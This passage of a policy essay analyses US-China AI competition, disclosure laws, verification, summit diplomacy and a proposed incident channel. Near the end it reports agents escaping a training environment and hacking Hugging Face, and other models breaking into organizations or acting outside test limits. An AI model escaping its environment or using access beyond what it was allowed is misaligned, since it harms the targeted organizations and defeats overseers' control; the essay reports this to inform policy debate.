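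Han and colleagues also tested a penalty in which an exposed developer lost its income in every later round, and found that this made no difference in a short race. To work, the penalty has to affect the prize for winning. If exposure disqualified a developer from winning, a 2% chance of exposure in each round would be enough in this example, because a developer that cut corners would have only about a 26% chance of getting through all 67 rounds unnoticed. But somebody would need the power to disqualify it. A regulator might be able to do that to a company, but it would be harder to penalise a government building AI for its own armed forces, which has no customers to lose.

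In a follow-up, *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020), Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues found less corner-cutting when a few developers had many more competitors than the rest. Regulators might then influence a whole industry by focusing on those few, though this wouldn't help much in a race between two states.

### When only one side is open

Exposure is probably more likely in some countries than in others. Suppose, in the example above, that outsiders would expose an unsafe American developer 60% of the time and an unsafe Chinese one 20% of the time. At those rates, leaving aside accidents and the prize, the American developer would do best to be safe, whatever the Chinese one did. The Chinese developer would then do best to cut corners, gaining an advantage by earning 1.9 a round to the American's 1.1.

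American and European laws already require some openness. California's law, in force since January 2026, makes large developers publish a safety framework explaining how they test for and manage catastrophic risks. They must also report serious incidents to the state within 15 days. New York will have similar rules from January 2027, with a 72-hour deadline for incident reports, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). In the European Union, developers of the most capable models must keep detailed technical documents for regulators and publish a summary of their training data.

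A foreign government can read whatever companies publish under these laws, and could learn which dangers a company tests for and which results would make the company hold back a model. Incident reports go to officials in confidence, and California lets companies remove trade secrets and security details from what they publish. The laws therefore reveal mostly safety practice, which a rival can't easily use to build a better model, but they reveal little about how capable a company's hidden models are. The EU's rules also apply to Chinese companies that offer their models in the EU.

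Chinese developers also reveal quite a lot, and in one respect more than the leading American companies do. Many of them release their models' weights, so anyone can run the models, test them and count their parameters. DeepSeek's technical report on its V3 model, from December 2024, gave enough detail for a rough check. The model uses 37 billion parameters for each token, and the company said it had trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. At the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, training took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. DeepSeek reported 2.8 million hours of chip time, which implies that each chip managed about 330 trillion useful operations a second, a plausible rate at roughly a sixth of its theoretical maximum. But the report left out the cost of earlier experiments, and published weights don't show what a company is holding back.

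Other evidence comes from companies' accounts and from leaks. Z.ai and MiniMax, two Chinese AI companies, had to publish financial accounts to sell shares in Hong Kong in January 2026. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines a leaked transcript in which DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, discusses the company's computing and Huawei's AI systems. The analysts compared his statements with technical papers and supply-chain data, and examined whether another company, Meituan, could have trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese-made chips, as it claimed.

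The Chinese government publishes some totals of its own. *More Than Meets the AI* (Hanso, 2025) reports that China had 633 large data centres and 14 national supercomputing centres in 2023. These totals include a lot of ordinary computing, so outsiders can learn little about AI from them. China's internet regulator also lists the chatbots it has approved for public use. Companies have to test them first, but the tests mostly check for forbidden content, and the rules don't cover models that a company keeps to itself.

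Outsiders can also estimate how many chips China can make. AI chips need a special kind of fast memory, which China struggles to produce. Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much of this memory as China could supply in 2028, Huawei's output would be only about 11% of Nvidia's. This is a useful limit on how many chips a hidden project could have, although it leaves out the foreign chips that Chinese companies already own or rent abroad. In *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, ChinaTalk attempts to estimate the whole country's computing power and hopes that the American government secretly has a credible estimate.

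So outsiders know a fair amount about China's released models and something about its compute, but much less about its safety practice or its unreleased models. Gruetzemacher and colleagues, who facilitated the Intelligence Rising games, warn more generally that people who have only public information about AI probably have a limited or flawed picture of what is going on.

A disclosure may also have different effects in China and the United States, because public opinion puts less pressure on Beijing than on Washington. The Chinese government can punish a careless company severely, but it can also censor the story if the company's work serves the state's purposes.

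### The silos in the desert

Private analysts have exposed sites much more alarming than a data centre. In June 2021, Decker Eveleth and Jeffrey Lewis of the Middlebury Institute in California used commercial satellite pictures to find about 120 missile silos under construction in the desert near Yumen, in western China. The builders had covered many of them with inflatable domes, which stood out as a regular grid. Four weeks later, Matt Korda and Hans Kristensen of the Federation of American Scientists reported a second field near Hami, with room for perhaps 110 more. An analyst at a US Air Force research institute described a third in August. For decades, China had operated only about 20 silos for its long-range missiles.

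The discovery did not calm anyone. US Strategic Command, which runs American nuclear forces, responded that the public had discovered "what we have been saying all along" about a growing threat. Its commander called China's build-up breathtaking. The Chinese government offered no explanation, and some Chinese commentators suggested that the sites were wind farms. Lewis proposed a less frightening possibility, that China might be planning to move a small number of missiles among many silos so that an attacker wouldn't know which ones to hit.

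Exposure didn't stop the construction either. By the end of 2025, the Pentagon thought China had probably loaded more than 100 missiles into the three fields. No treaty limited Chinese silos, so the build-up the analysts had revealed broke no agreement, and there was no inspectorate or agreed procedure for dealing with it.

It is harder to say whether publicity made the arms race worse. Strategic Command's response suggests that the American government already knew, in which case the analysts mainly informed the public. Their evidence was more convincing than a general's warning, because anyone could check it and the analysts had no budget to defend. The alarm was largely accurate, unlike the British one of 1909. But it strengthened the argument for more American weapons, and China said nothing to counter the worst interpretation.

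If analysts found a hidden Chinese data centre the size of Colossus 2, Washington would probably react much as it did to China's missile silos. Horinger caused less alarm partly because it turned out to be small. China could have made the silos less frightening by saying how many missiles it planned to put in them, though American officials would have wanted a way to check.

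## How much openness have the United States and China accepted?

So far, the United States and China have agreed to talk about AI and to warn each other about serious incidents. Neither has agreed to declare its chips, admit inspectors or slow down.

### Geneva and Beijing

The two governments held their first official meeting on AI in Geneva in May 2024, and it went badly. According to MacCarthy and Schonander's Brookings Institution commentary, *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (2026), the United States sent technical experts while China sent political and foreign policy officials. The conversation drifted to politics and trade. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* suggests that China treated the talks partly as a way to steady the whole relationship, as it had with climate talks, while the United States wanted a specialized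 channel for managing AI risks.

That November, President Biden and Xi Jinping both affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. MacCarthy and Schonander point out that neither leader made his commitment conditional on the other's. Both already favored the policy, so their officials only had to negotiate when and how to announce it.

Even this short declaration left room for disagreement. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) describes the leaders as also agreeing to keep AI out of nuclear command and control systems. Sun Chenghao, a researcher at Tsinghua University in Beijing, thinks a complete ban on AI in those systems is unrealistic and that the two countries still need to find acceptable red lines, according to his essay in *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial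 Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026).

Presidents Trump and Xi returned to the subject in Beijing in May 2026. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that the two countries would "set up a protocol" on best practices for keeping powerful models away from "nonstate actors". A Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman said more generally that the leaders had agreed to hold a dialogue between the two governments (Zhu, 2026, *Sino-US cooperation on AI on the table*). Trade negotiators took over the preparations, and a commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai predicted that the talks would therefore lean toward export controls.

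### The incident channel

The weeks before the next summit were not promising. On 8 September, Bessent said, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." On the same day, three US agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Moonshot, of large-scale distillation (training a model on the output of someone else's), and said the Chinese government probably knew. China called the accusation "groundless" (Lim and Kok, 2026, *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*).

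On 20 September, Bessent met Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York and proposed that each country notify the other of AI incidents that could threaten national security. Officials had also discussed sharing information about AI risks, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel*. China's commerce ministry called the talks the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultations (Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026)).

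Xi's state visit to Washington followed a few days later. Trump wrote beforehand that he wanted to leave AI policy "exactly where it is" and that this was "China's position also". Hours later, Xi stood beside him and said the two countries had a responsibility to keep AI under human control. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) contrasts Trump's public dismissal of such measures with his Treasury secretary's proposal for a formal channel.

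At the end of the visit, both governments announced an AI dialogue and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes their separate but almost identical texts. The White House text uses "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for the technology, and his officials said that both leaders had agreed on the term (CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026)). The Chinese text still refers to AI. If the governments differ even over the name, they may well have trouble agreeing on what counts as an incident.

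In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said the dialogue would also cover how to assess advanced models before deployment, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). A week later, neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

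### Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI, while Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety (EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026)). The next day, Bessent said the two leaders had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement, and he called this one of the trip's main achievements (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)).

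The official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), includes Xi's general call for human control but no agreement about military operations. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither side has explained how such an agreement would work. Compliance would be very hard to check, because someone observing a missile launch can't tell whether a person or a program approved it. Neither Xinhua's account nor Bessent's mentions whether the AI talks promised for November took place. The presidents are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

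None of these meetings produced anything that one side could verify about the other:

| Meeting | Information that would pass between governments | Means of checking | Written record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geneva, May 2024 | Views on AI risks and policy | None | Separate summaries |
| Biden and Xi, November 2024 | None | None | Separate statements of one principle |
| Beijing, May 2026 | Perhaps best practices for securing models | None | Separate summaries |
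| Washington, September 2026 | Views on risks and benefits, and warnings of incidents | None. Each side decides what to report. | Two nearly identical texts |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | None announced | None | A Chinese summary that leaves out the military agreement Bessent described |

### What each side could lose

A country that expects to stay ahead has little reason to pause or to show its rival how it got ahead. Bessent seems to see the United States as such a country. After Shenzhen, he said that American laboratories needed to keep their lead because it was the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models, and that China was probably "many years behind" in chips.

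The lead in models looks less secure. Bloomberg Intelligence estimated in October that the best Chinese models trailed American ones by about 3% on benchmark scores, down from 9% in May and 15% earlier in the year, according to China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026). If the gap between unreleased models is closing too, the United States might gain by agreeing to limits while it is still ahead, and China would have less reason to accept them.

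Bessent's remark in September leaves open what he would do if China offered to pause. The Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) notes that Chinese cooperation might or might not change his mind. His comments after Shenzhen suggest it would not, because someone who thinks safety depends on being ahead would want to keep racing even if the other side slowed down.

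China faces a different problem, because an honest declaration of its chips would show Washington how short of them it is and perhaps which suppliers to cut off next. The United States is looking for gaps in its chip controls. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department moved to restrict Chinese companies' use of advanced chips in overseas data centres. Beijing has objected to measures that could stop it from catching up, and it would have trouble telling a safety inspection from research for the next round of controls.

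The accusations of copying create a similar difficulty for the United States. Officials who believe Chinese companies are already stealing from American models are unlikely to want Chinese inspectors in the labs that build them.

Shortly before the September meeting, Chinese state television set out two conditions for talks in a post. The two sides should separate genuine security threats from ordinary technological competition, and the United States should prove that any rules also bind its own companies. The broadcaster suggested that Washington first investigate companies such as Anthropic, publish the purposes and rules of their "identification mechanisms", and have outsiders audit them.

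The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank in Washington, argues that the United States has mostly met the second condition. It cites state investigations of OpenAI and the Illinois law on independent audits. It also notes that the federal government delayed or restricted the release of some American models while exempting Chinese models with open weights. But the audits don't start until 2028, and the think tank itself calls the federal system secret, so a Chinese official could reasonably reply that nobody can check whether its rules work.

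Beijing also has a selfish reason to want more openness. The Center for American Progress suggests that the Communist Party probably feels in control of its own laboratories and worries more that an American company will rush out an uncontrollable model. A rogue AI that caused chaos in China could threaten the party's rule. This is an American guess about Chinese thinking, but it fits Xi's repeated emphasis on human control.

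Scholars at Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) support cooperation and put much of the blame for its absence on Washington. Xiao Qian, the centre's deputy director, wants better communication about major incidents and joint discussions of safety testing. She says American talk of "winning the AI race" makes both harder. Sun expects mutual transparency about nuclear weapons and other strategic systems to remain difficult, so he would start with less sensitive subjects, such as loss of control over AI and its unreliable answers. Neither Xiao's essay nor Sun's proposes that China disclose its compute or its unreleased models. A September CISS commentary argues that the United States has largely shaped the dialogue because Beijing lacks a clear public agenda.

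### Three ideas of what the talks are for

MacCarthy and Schonander want the dialogue to stay modest. Technical officials would meet regularly to compare how they test models for dangerous abilities and keep them under control. Each country would adopt safety practices because they were worth adopting anyway, not in exchange for concessions. MacCarthy and Schonander call this approach "parallel," a term they borrow from Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, another Washington think tank.

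This approach avoids the problem of verification. If a country benefits from a safety test whatever its rival does, it doesn't need to check whether the rival runs the test too. But the approach would do little to slow the race, because for most racers slowing down is worthwhile only if the others do the same. MacCarthy and Schonander accept that limit, and they think red lines and restrictions on releasing models could come later, once the two sides had built a minimum of trust.

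The Center for American Progress doubts there is time for that. Before the September talks, it urged the United States to ask directly whether China was open to pacing. It proposed an "AI red phone", a shared definition of a genuine security threat, a working group on pacing, a commitment to publish research on keeping AI under control, and a joint statement by the two presidents. The texts published that month included something like the red phone and a promise of more talks, but didn't mention pacing.

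Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, also wants an agreement with some limits on China and modest ones on the United States. James Andrew Lewis, who has negotiated with China, said at a Brookings event that arms control was not a suitable framework for now. He thought the two countries saw the risks too differently and lacked the data for such negotiations.

Some former American officials value the talks mainly for what the United States might learn about China. Jeannette Chu, who handled export controls at the US embassy in Beijing, said dialogue is "how we get visibility into where China is going". She added that without it the United States would be less able to understand China's vulnerabilities, let alone exploit them (Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). Her argument might persuade sceptics in Washington to support talks, but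 it would also give Chinese officials a good reason to say as little as possible.

Someone has to do the work between summits. According to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, leaders' support will produce "a channel rather than a process" unless each country has agencies that can test models, set thresholds and act on the results.

### Research that rivals could share

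Bucknall and colleagues ask which kinds of safety research two rivals could work on together at the least risk. They consider whether joint work could advance AI's dangerous abilities generally, help the rival more than oneself, expose other national secrets, or let the rival do damage, for example by hiding a back door in shared software.

By these standards, they consider two areas relatively safe:

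- **Verification methods.** Working out how to measure the compute used in a training run probably won't make anyone's models more capable. One partner could build in a secret way to cheat, so they suggest developing the tools in public and paying people to find flaws.
- **Protocols.** These are shared procedures and standards, such as a common definition of an AI incident. They mostly write down what both sides already know, although governments sometimes manipulate standards to favor their own companies.

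Shared infrastructure and joint testing look riskier. A computing cluster built for safety research could also train dangerous models. Testing whether an AI system could help someone build a nuclear weapon may require information about nuclear weapons.

The paper does not compare how useful these areas are, so the safest may not be the most useful. A shared definition of an incident is safe partly because it reveals so little. Verification research is more promising for slowing a race, since governments would trust a monitoring system more if their own scientists had helped design it. American and Soviet scientists jointly tested methods for verifying nuclear explosions during the Cold War.

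The paper also casts some doubt on the Center for American Progress's proposal to publish all research on controlling AI. The think tank argues that better control methods give no lasting competitive advantage, and that the United States might benefit from publishing them even if China didn't reciprocate, because Chinese models would become safer. The United States did something similar in the early 1960s, when it gave the Soviet Union basic designs for devices that prevent the unauthorized use of nuclear weapons. But Bucknall and colleagues note that some safety methods, such as training a model on people's ratings of its answers, also improve performance. Publishing such a method could make a rival's AI more capable as well as safer.

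### What an incident channel can do

Incidents at American and Chinese companies in the summer of 2026 showed why governments might need one. In July, a swarm of about 700 OpenAI agents escaped from a training environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models. Anthropic found that its own models had broken into three other organizations. Google's Gemini and Moonshot's Kimi K3 also acted outside the limits of their tests, according to the German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety* (2026).

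If a similar swarm got into a Chinese power company, officials in Beijing would have to decide quickly whether it was an accident or an American attack. Xiao warns that such failures may increasingly look like hostile acts. Sun thinks named contacts, agreed categories of incident and emergency procedures could help each side establish the facts before it retaliates. He adds that the two countries wouldn't need to trust each other first.

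An apology alone wouldn't be very convincing, since a deliberate attacker could make the same one. Suppose Beijing initially thinks there is a 30% chance that the attack was deliberate. If Washington would call to apologize in either case, the call shouldn't change that estimate. But suppose Washington also hands over the details needed to stop the intrusion, which it would do after 90% of accidents but only 10% of deliberate attacks. Beijing's estimate should then fall to 0.03/(0.03 + 0.63), or about 5%. The channel will be most useful if the caller can send technical evidence as well as reassurance.

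One government also has to make the call, and the other has to answer it. In 1999, American officials couldn't reach their Chinese counterparts after US planes mistakenly bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, and the Chinese military refused a call during the balloon crisis of 2023. In an AI incident, the company involved will usually know before its government does. Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore, told Lim and Kok that the proposal lacked a role for the private sector. If a company hides an escape or fails to notice it, its government won't know to warn the other.

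Harjani also expected the channel to change little about the competition. A government could report every accident promptly and still race as fast as it liked. Its rival would learn how many chips the government had, or what its unreleased models could do, only if an accident revealed it. A report that an unreleased model had broken into a well-defended network would show how capable the model was, and might even prompt the other country to speed up, as in Ding's model of safety warnings.

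Incident reports could still affect the race by changing how dangerous each government thinks AI is. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who runs a research centre at Georgetown University, thinks honestly showing China what American companies have observed would be a powerful way to influence it. The Center for American Progress wanted American officials to begin the September talks with a technical briefing on the Hugging Face attack. If both governments came to fear losing control of AI more than losing the race, they would have a reason to slow down together. Each would still need a way to check that the other had slowed down, which the incident channel doesn't provide.
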